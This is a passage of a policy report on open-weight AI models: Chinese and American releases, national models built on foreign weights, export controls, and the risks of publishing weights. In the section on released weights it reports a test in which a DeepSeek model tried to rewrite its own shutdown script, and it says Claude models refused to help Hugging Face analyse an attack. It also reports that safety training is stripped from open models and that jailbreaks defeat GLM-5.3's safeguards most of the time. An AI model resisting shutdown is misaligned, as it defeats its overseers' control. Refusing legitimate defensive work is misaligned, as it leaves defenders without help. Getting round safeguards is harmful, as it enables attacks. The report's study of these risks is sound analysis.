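Chinese open models led in quality before they led in downloads. The best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads the following summer. Their lead in quality was fairly small, but Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead can make a model much more widely used. Most people have no reason to choose the second-best model when every model is free to download.

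The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the success of open models to lower costs, narrower performance gaps and a desire for more control over AI. Language coverage also helped Qwen, which supports 119 languages and which AI Singapore used to build a model for South-East Asia. AI Singapore also built on Apertus because of its open training data, so the same organisation can choose one model for its language coverage and another for its openness.

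Fully open models are much less popular than models with secret training data, which suggests that public inspection is not a strong attraction. The models of AI2, which publishes OLMo's data and code, gained 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen had ten times as many in February 2026 alone. OLMo has less money behind it, so a lack of interest in openness may not explain the whole gap. But even academic researchers, who have the skills and motive to study a model's training, often choose Qwen. Among papers that used a single family of models, 22 per cent used Qwen, compared with 1.9 per cent for Google's Gemma and 0.7 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* warns against reading the rise of open-weight models in research as a movement towards transparency.

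Access to the weights also mattered because it gave users a model that nobody else could restrict, even when they had no need to inspect it first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one. The staff then used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that they could run themselves, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

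Openness about methods probably helped the Chinese companies' reputation among engineers. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, and large models that use only some of their parameters for each token are now standard. The papers that Hugging Face's users like best come largely from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Qwen, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. An engineer who admires a paper may well try the model, but this kind of trust comes from reading the developer's account rather than checking it.

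Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says that Chinese open models are becoming important research samples for institutions abroad. As with DeepSeek, though, these institutions have mostly studied the models after people began adopting them.

### The American reply

The US government endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan describes American open models as strategically valuable because they could become worldwide standards in some areas of business and research. It leaves each developer to decide whether to publish its models and proposes, among other measures, making it easier for start-ups and universities to get computing power.

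American companies were already returning to open releases. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and by the following spring they had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's models combined. From August 2025 to March 2026, Nvidia's models gained 30.7 million downloads and IBM's gained 8.6 million. The start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot launched K3. Reflection AI, another American start-up, has a data centre partnership with South Korea, so national developers may soon have to compete at home with American open models as well as Chinese ones.

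These companies face a harder financial problem than OpenAI and Anthropic do, because anyone can host the models they publish. Brookings notes that investors put far less money into open-weight start-ups than into the two leading closed developers. It also cites Linux and Android as proof that companies can make large profits on top of open systems. But Google earns money from Android through advertising and an app store, and few AI start-ups have either.

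On 24 July 2026 more than 250 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter in favour of open models that appears on Microsoft's website. The signatories argue that open weights spread AI to more businesses, increase competition and keep customers from being tied to one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the US government to widen access to computing, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

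Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend.

| Some of the signatories | What they sell | How open weights help them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Chips | Customers who run their own models buy or rent chips |
| Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI | Computing and hosting | They can host models that other companies paid to train |
| Meta, Mistral, Reflection | AI models, some with open weights | A restriction could stop their releases |
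| DoorDash, Uber, Spotify | Consumer services | Their AI costs fall |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Investment in start-ups | New companies can start without training a model |

OpenAI and Google also signed, although they keep their best models closed. The letter does not commit any company to publish anything, so signing requires little of them. Days earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Anthropic did not sign. Hugging Face and Interconnects, the company behind Lambert and Brand's figures, both did. Two of the main sources on Chinese adoption therefore also campaign for American open models. Their download counts come from public data that others can check, but they have a reason to stress how far America is behind.

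The signatories have an interest in the outcome, but that does not make their arguments wrong. Competition among hosts does lower prices, and Hetzner's low prices are an example. The signatories say much less about who should pay to train the models, whereas national developers pay for training with public money.

The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The signatories call it a normal and widely used technique and want the law to deal separately with companies that take value from closed models unlawfully. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had just accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable and by using advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train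 its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed about the remedy, saying that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. His statement does not address the claim about the chips, and Nvidia has an interest in selling to as many AI developers as possible. Kratsios left room for doubt about what the chips were for by saying "likely."

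The dates limit how much distillation could explain. Because of the June suspension, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched K3. Unless Moonshot had some other access to it, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages of training, and most of the work on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model must have come earlier.

If Kratsios is right about the chips, then at least for training, Moonshot got round the shortage that supposedly pushed it towards open weights. It would still have lacked the machines to serve all its customers, so publishing the weights would still have helped. His accusation matters more for countries that hope to copy the Chinese companies because, if it is true, a national developer that obeys export rules and the terms of American APIs would be competing against a model built with help it could not lawfully use.

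## National models built on foreign weights, and the threats to that supply

Governments, like businesses, build on the weights that American and Chinese companies publish. In CNAS's index of national model projects, most of those that name their base model adapted a foreign open-weight one, and three-fifths of those foreign bases are American. Meta's Llama is the most common, and Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tie for second. Almost no projects used Chinese models before 2025, but some in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now use Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built AlemLLM with help from 01.AI.

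If a foreign company stops publishing its weights, a national project built on them has nothing newer to use. CNAS finds that the number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year because governments worry that foreign providers may cut them off. These models now make up about 40 per cent of all model projects.

### Three adapted models

In September 2025, Abu Dhabi's G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2-Think, a 32-billion-parameter model built on Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba had published a year earlier. Qwen supplied the language ability and most of the general knowledge, and the Abu Dhabi team trained it further to work through mathematics, science and programming problems step by step. Abu Dhabi had been training Falcon from scratch since 2023, so the United Arab Emirates did not need Qwen for lack of a domestic model.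 In January 2026 the university released K2-Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model built on a base that the university trained itself.

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. The first versions, in 2023, were small and trained from scratch. AI Singapore built later versions on the American models Llama and Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen, a Chinese model. It has since adapted Apertus, a Swiss model.

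Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, presented Latam-GPT in February 2026 as a joint effort with institutions in other Latin American countries. The model started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and had a budget of about $550,000. Training that version of Llama took 7 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Meta's documentation. At $2 an hour, a low price for an H100, the chips alone would cost $14 million, or about 25 times the Latam-GPT budget. With $550,000, Chile could adapt a large model or train a very small one.

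### Is an adapted model sovereign?

On Ukraine's view that sovereignty means owning the adaptation, all three models qualify, provided they run on machines that the country controls.

But the adapter cannot easily undo some of the original developer's decisions, such as the choice of vocabulary. Every token a model reads or writes takes chip time. If the base model splits a Khmer sentence into three times as many tokens as the same sentence in English, a Cambodian ministry will wait longer and pay more for every letter it summarises. The adapter can change the vocabulary, but then has to retrain part of the model. Political behaviour can carry over too, as the Swedish tests of Chinese models suggest, and the adapter can't trace its source without the training data.

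A base model's licence terms also carry over to models built on it. Anyone who distributes a model built on Llama 3.1 must begin its name with "Llama", which is why AI Singapore's versions have names such as Llama-SEA-LION. Abu Dhabi's K2-Think is built on a Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, released under Apache 2.0, which has no such rule. Its developers therefore had more legal freedom than Chile's, who built on the American Llama.

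*Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. An essay in Lawfare, a US website on law and security, compares free Chinese weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China supplied to poorer countries two decades ago. Ethiopia came to depend on such a network, and needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power.

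The comparison with Ethiopia's telephone network overstates how hard it is to switch models. Replacing a telephone network means digging up equipment and buying more, while a country that has taken only a model's weights can load a different file on the same chips. The software around the model may need few changes, because programs such as vLLM serve different models through the same interface. The danger is greater if the weights come in a package with Chinese chips, a Chinese cloud and Chinese engineers, which is the essay's main worry.

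An adapted model therefore gives a country control over the copy it holds but not the ability to produce its successor, which matters more as time passes. Fine-tuning brings useful gains on narrow tasks, as it did for Ticino's translations. Larger gains in general ability have mostly come from new base models, so a national model that cannot change its base will fall behind however well its developers adapt it.

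### Meta and Alibaba

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. A year later the company introduced a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Chile can keep using Llama 3.1 under its licence, and other projects that started from Llama can keep using their versions. But they can no longer expect Meta to provide a better free replacement every year or so, as a project planned in 2024 reasonably could have.

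*Open weights are quietly closing up*, a post that an AI news site reproduced in May 2026, argues that people can no longer take competitive open-weight models for granted. Alibaba gave some grounds for that worry in September 2025, when it began selling its largest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-Max, only through an API while still publishing the weights of smaller ones. This makes commercial sense for a company in Alibaba's position, because the smaller models bring developers to its cloud and the largest one can earn money directly.

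Alibaba has not retreated very far, however. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, referred to an open-source version of Qwen3.8-Max, which has more than 2 trillion parameters (荣, 2026). Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, of similar size, remained closed. Companies that publish weights for commercial reasons decide again with every model, and a national developer has no contract that obliges them to keep publishing.

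### The talks in Beijing

The Chinese government became a second source of uncertainty in the summer. On 8 July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, according to The Wire China (2026). The strictest option was barring public release. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the start of the talks to June and lists light registration as the mildest option. It advises readers to stop assuming that the leading Chinese companies will publish every future model.

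Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping called for openness in his Shanghai speech. Many observers took this as settling whether China would crack down on open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that openness was one of four views on AI that Xi offered, and that another called for "security and controllability". He judged that the government wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

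### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies would not be allowed to export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

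A large model's core technology would fall into the restricted group if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The draft also restricts models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibits the export of those trained on "core data", whatever their size.

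Most of the models that national developers adapt are far below the numerical limits. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Alibaba trained the Qwen 2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter model beneath K2-Think needed at most 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12), or about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of the computation limit, and the model's parameter count is about a sixtieth of the parameter limit. A small model is also unlikely to rank in the world's top ten. A new Qwen model of that size would therefore need no licence unless Alibaba trained it on sensitive data.

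Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above the limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 notes that it has ranked in the top ten, which would be enough to require a licence. The ranking may change several times while a company trains a model, so the company could not know at the start whether it would need a licence at the end.

How the draft treats a restricted model depends on how foreigners get it. The ministry's spokesperson explained the differences in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

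| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, an app or a website | No export licence needed |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | No export licence needed |
| Leaves online a model it has already published | No export licence needed |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Licence needed, but granted automatically |
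| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but granted automatically where the risk is controllable |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Licence needed |

The ministry said automatic licensing lets exports proceed almost as soon as the company files the form, and presented this as support for open source. Because the draft exempts published technology, it does not apply to anything a foreign developer has already downloaded.

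Still, the rules in the table are nearly the opposite of what a national developer would want. They don't cover a foreign API, which gives the customer the least control, and they are strictest for a private copy on the customer's own machines. Kazakhstan reportedly got the base model for AlemLLM as a private copy. A similar deal for one of the best Chinese models would need the ministry's permission, so other governments that want a strong Chinese model under their own control would do better to wait for a public release.

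America's AI diffusion framework of January 2025 also used 10^26 operations as a limit, and controlled the export of closed weights above it but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, says the American rules discriminated between countries while China's concern the act of exporting. But China's draft promises easier terms to members of its World AI Cooperation Organisation.

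### What happened after the announcement

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect at once. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any listed technology, even if the export was already under way on 16 October. This applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

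Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, but it didn't name the models. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The claim therefore rests on one account close to the state, which had a strong incentive to reassure foreign customers.

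Other releases support this. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A strict ministry could have made an example of GLM-5.3, because China's draft catalogue also restricts AI techniques for finding software vulnerabilities and prohibits those for generating malicious code, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model much better than its predecessor at developing attack code. No final catalogue seems to have followed in the three weeks after comments closed on 15 November, so the registration duty still applies.

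Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, predicted that China's most powerful models were unlikely to stay freely downloadable. CNAS, in its October analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The releases since then are evidence against an imminent closure. But the ministry now learns of important releases in advance, and once the catalogue is final it could stop one by withholding a licence that it previously granted automatically. Before October it had to call companies to a meeting.

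Even a partial closure could hurt national developers. If Beijing held back only the models above the limits, they could still adapt small Chinese ones. But companies often train their small models on the answers of their large ones, and outsiders could no longer do that with their own copies of the withheld models.

### American moves against Chinese models

The U.S. government has so far restricted Chinese models mainly in its own offices and those of its contractors. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, some officials wanted to go further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to the consultancy Trivium China, in the same weeks that the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (2026), Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies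 warns that the United States bet on the most advanced models and may be losing ground commercially to a cheaper, open alternative.

Opponents of a ban included the signatories of the July open letter and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Brookings argued that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Anthropic sees Chinese AI as a serious threat but considers the release of weights irrelevant. A ban on downloads would not affect what it thinks may be the most dangerous model, one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military.

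These proposals had not produced a general ban on open-weight models by November, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### Could a government ban a download?

If Congress made it illegal to use Kimi K3 in the United States, Hugging Face, an American company, would have to take down the files, and Amazon and Microsoft would stop hosting the model. Publicly traded companies would tell their staff to delete it. Most paid use would probably end within weeks, since it runs through a few large firms that obey the law.

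The rest would be harder to stop. The files would still be on Chinese sites such as ModelScope and on thousands of private disks. A company could adapt the model and rename it, which the House committees warned firms can already do. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base, so an inspector who had both sets could often recognise the original. But the inspector would first need a reason to ask for the company's weights, because a company can offer a model through its website without publishing them.

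Sanctions would work similarly. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Americans could no longer pay for its API, but people who run its published weights pay it nothing. Lawyers at large companies might still advise against using the weights, and the threat of sanctions alone could achieve much of what a ban would.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because companies need them to train their next models. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, doubts that export controls can still decide who leads in AI. Both positions are compatible with the limited conclusion that Washington can make a Chinese model troublesome for American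 businesses to use but cannot stop its use worldwide.

An American ban on Chinese models would affect foreign governments indirectly. It would not bind AI Singapore, which could keep using Qwen on its own machines. But American cloud providers might be reluctant to host a national model built on a Chinese base, and American partners might be more cautious about working with its developer. The order against DeepSeek in US civilian agencies already covers other companies' products built with it. Abu Dhabi had particular reason to care about this when it moved K2-Think to its own base model, since G42 depends on American chips, though the university may simply have wanted a better model.

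### What national developers can do

A government's cheapest precaution is to store copies of each year's best open-weight models, with their licences, whether or not it has the chips to run them yet. Even Kimi K3 fits on a single hard disk. Copies would preserve access to today's models, but companies may still decide not to publish next year's.

Beyond that, a developer can change its base, train from scratch or work with other countries.

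| Response | Main cost | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the base model | Repeating the adaptation and the tests | One company closing its models or tightening its licence | A general end to good open releases |
| Train from scratch | About a hundred times as much computing, and specialist staff | Any foreign decision about weights | The supply of chips, and a gap in quality |
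| Pool efforts | Agreement on money, languages and control | Any foreign decision about weights | The supply of chips, and a partner's withdrawal |

#### Changing the base

AI Singapore has repeatedly changed its base model, which it could do because its collected text, questions and answers in Thai or Tamil, tests and staff experience are useful with any model. The adapted weights don't carry over, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one particular base model. A LoRA file trained for Llama doesn't work with Qwen, for example, so the developer has to run the training again.

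A.X K1 gives a rough idea of the cost of moving to a new base model. Its main training run, on 10 trillion tokens with about 33 billion parameters in use for each, took about 1.75 million chip-hours. If AI Singapore moved to a new 32-billion-parameter base and trained it on 100 billion tokens of regional text, it would need about a hundredth of that, or 17,500 chip-hours, which is about a week on a hundred chips. At the $7 an hour that South Korea pays for a newer chip, this would cost around $120,000, compared with $12 million for A.X K1's main run. Failed runs, testing and salaries would add to both.

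At that price, a developer can afford to maintain adaptations of two base models from different countries. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, AI Singapore would already have a version built on Gemma or Apertus, and if Google stopped, AI Singapore would have one built on Qwen. Meta's retreat was not a disaster for national developers because other good base models were available. The plan fails only if nearly everyone stops publishing, but it does little for a country with political reasons to reject both American and Chinese models.

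#### Training from scratch

Training a model from scratch answers the political objection to foreign weights and frees the developer from other people's licences. It also trains engineers, who remain in the country when the model is out of date. But the country has to keep paying for new models. If it trains one and stops, in three years it will have an old model, as will a country that downloaded Llama in 2024, but it will have spent far more.

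Training a national model from scratch makes most sense for countries that can pay for several generations of models, as South Korea plans to, or that need something foreign companies will not supply, such as Switzerland's lawful and fully public training data. For others, a smaller programme they can afford is better understood as insurance, because it keeps a team able to train a model while most government services run on the best adapted foreign model.

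#### Pooling efforts

Several countries together can afford more than each can alone. Latam-GPT pools text and expertise from across Latin America, and Europe's OpenEuroLLM project brings together 20 organisations on a budget of €37.4 million. But even if ten countries each matched the 20 million francs that the ETH Board allocated to the Swiss initiative for four years, they would have only 200 million francs, less than a tenth of what South Korea intends to spend on its frontier programme.

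Partners may find it easier to agree on money than on priorities. Each will want its own languages well represented, and they will have to decide whose chips to train on and whose law governs the data. A partner can also leave after an election. The remaining partners would be secure only if they held the weights and training code themselves and had not relied on the departing country to run the model.

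Publishing weights lets countries pool their work more loosely, without these negotiations. AI Singapore never joined the Swiss initiative, but could adapt Apertus because ETH Zurich and EPFL had published it. If ten countries published their models, each would have nine others it could build on that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. This gives a national developer a reason to release its weights, which it would not need to do just to control its own copy.

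Singapore could have used Apertus even if it had published nothing itself. Each country gains most when others pay for training and it downloads the results, so sharing weights this way could leave too few countries training good models. Governments could reduce the temptation to leave training to others by taking turns, with one country publishing a new base model each year and the rest committing in advance to take their turns. Each model would also have to be good enough to adapt, and so far few national models trained from scratch have attracted developers abroad as Apertus has.

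## The risks of a release that cannot be withdrawn

A national model that other countries would want to adapt would also interest criminals and hostile governments, and its developer could not take it back. The case against publishing such a model consists of three claims about released weights and a conclusion drawn from them:

1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. Users can remove a model's safety training by training it further.
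3. The developer cannot see or stop misuse of a downloaded copy.
4. A developer should therefore keep a model private if it is capable enough to do serious harm.

### After the download

The claim that released weights cannot be recalled is hard to dispute. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, turned out after its release to be able to produce sexual images of children. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. A downloaded model becomes less useful to attackers as software owners fix the flaws it can find, but many owners never install the fixes and remain at risk from old models.

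Removing safety training is common. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of model versions on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* But the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, finds that the results are uncertain for the largest models, which often perform worse afterward.

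Attackers may need little effort to misuse an open-weight model. SaferAI, a safety group, tested one from Z.ai, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai added safeguards to the later GLM-5.3, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, as they describe in Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models.

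Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the filters that run on the developer's servers. In a test by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Releasing weights can also make misuse harder for the developer to detect. OpenAI and Microsoft once disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI said it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines, according to *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that fear of exposure had held attackers back from using the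 best AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed that fear. This is plausible but hard to test, because attackers who run a model privately leave its developer no records. In August 2026, researchers found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This does not establish that the agents used an open-weight model.

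Criminals misuse closed models too. The hackers OpenAI caught had chosen closed models, as NTIA pointed out. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI bypassed the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 in hundreds of ways that work on almost any request. But Google and xAI can fix their models for every user at once and close the accounts of people who abuse them.

The three claims mostly hold. The conclusion also depends on how much harm the model could enable beyond what people can already do without it.

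### What a national model adds

NTIA's 2024 report put this question at the centre of American policy on open weights. It compared the risk from open models with the risk from closed models and other existing technology, and the difference is the marginal risk. For a single release:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

NTIA judged that the extra help open models gave to foreign military research was unknown, and recommended that the government gather evidence before imposing restrictions. The best open models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so NTIA's caution is weak evidence about how to treat GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

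Releasing the weights of most national models adds little risk. About two-thirds of those trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and an attacker can download the far larger Kimi K3 for free. Someone looking for flaws in a bank's software has no reason to use a model that is two years behind. Releasing an adapted model usually adds even less risk, because its base model is already public.

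Some releases could add risks that existing open models do not. A model that writes unusually good Khmer could help fraudsters target Cambodians, although Qwen already covers 119 languages. Specialist training data is a bigger concern. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the data needed to adapt a model for a dangerous purpose, such as one in biology, is often harder to obtain than the model. If a health ministry fine-tuned a small model on unpublished pathogen research and released the weights, it could give away knowledge that no Chinese model contains.

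Size is only a rough guide to how risky a model is. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and that the new model was much better at attacking software. A national developer that started from a strong open model could produce a similar gain, perhaps by accident, while trying to build a good programming assistant.

A national model adds real risk once it can do something dangerous better than any model already available for download. South Korea is the most likely country to build such a model. Its start-up Motif has built a model that ranked tenth in the world, and the government's frontier programme aims higher.

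The standard for comparison also keeps rising. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out in June 2026. By July, Kimi K3 had beaten it, with CAISI scoring K3 at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, and in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the best. A Korean model that would have set the record in June would have been behind two others by September. A developer that makes this comparison when training starts will need to repeat it just before release, when the result may be more favourable to releasing the weights.

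### Does one strong open model justify another?

OpenAI relied on a comparison with existing models when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but OpenAI did not think it advanced the frontier substantially.

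Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each release. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release looks reckless, but the total increase can be large. Fifteen releases that each raise the most dangerous open capability by 5 per cent would more than double it, since 1.05^15 is about 2.08.

A rule can avoid this risk by allowing easy release only for models less capable than the best open one, because they cannot raise the maximum capability already openly available. DeepSeek adopted such a rule on 3 December 2026. It rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes the policy's three tiers, and *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) covers staged release.

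| Tier | How the model compares in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety tests, run without DeepSeek's server filters |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Strict safeguards, approval by an ethics committee, and staged release considered |
| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | No release unless DeepSeek has documented a safety margin |

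DeepSeek also promises to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which addresses the problem of small increases adding up. But the committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, and outsiders cannot check how it measures marginal risk for L3.

Almost every national model so far would fall in L1. Keeping such a model private would protect nobody, since a determined attacker has better models to choose from. The argument is weaker for a model that equals the best open one, because it may be easier to use, for instance if it runs on two chips instead of sixteen, and because attackers could switch to it if hosts took the other model down. Thinking Machines Lab had to consider ease of use for Inkling. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". The company also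 asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harm easier.

### Restricting, publishing and waiting

Anthropic makes the strongest case for restricting the best models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software exploits without human help, only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). If Anthropic had published the weights in April, defenders would have had no head start.

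Anthropic competes with Z.ai and earns its money from closed models, so it has an interest in this argument. But others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. It still trailed the leading closed models.

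Supporters of openness reply that defenders also need strong models that they can run without asking permission. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 in July because closed models had refused to help them analyse an attack. Open models are also cheaper to use for defence. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. At the lower prices, both a small hospital's security team and an attacker can afford many more attempts.

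Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a few companies from concentrating power, as reported in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This reason matters to countries that have just seen the US government switch off a model.

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects notes that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it, and he thinks this weakens the case for a ban. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, because victims would have noticed a wave of unusual attacks. But a month is short, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

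Several developers have tried options between immediate release and no release. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. A Concordia AI researcher believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Two weeks is enough for partners to find some flaws but hardly enough for hospitals and power companies to install fixes. Anthropic's tests a month later suggest that Z.ai had not used the delay to make the safeguards much harder to get round.

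Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in more stages. A developer would first offer the model through a monitored API, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's machines, then give it to vetted defenders, and finally publish the weights, provided the evidence from each stage supported moving to the next. The developer could stop at any point before publishing the weights, and a paid API would bring in some money in the meantime. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. The plan's weakness is that the company judges the evidence for its own release.

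Özcan and colleagues want shared standards because, without them, one company may publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Until such standards exist, a country that withholds a model achieves little if a Chinese or American company publishes an equivalent one, but a lot if its model would have been the first of its kind.

The lag between closed and open models is also getting shorter. UK AISI found that the best open models in mid-2026 matched the cyberattack ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A national developer whose model leads the open field could usefully lengthen that lag by delaying release. For a developer whose model trails the field by two years, a month of API access and a test by the national AI institute would be ample before release.

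### What the EU AI Act requires

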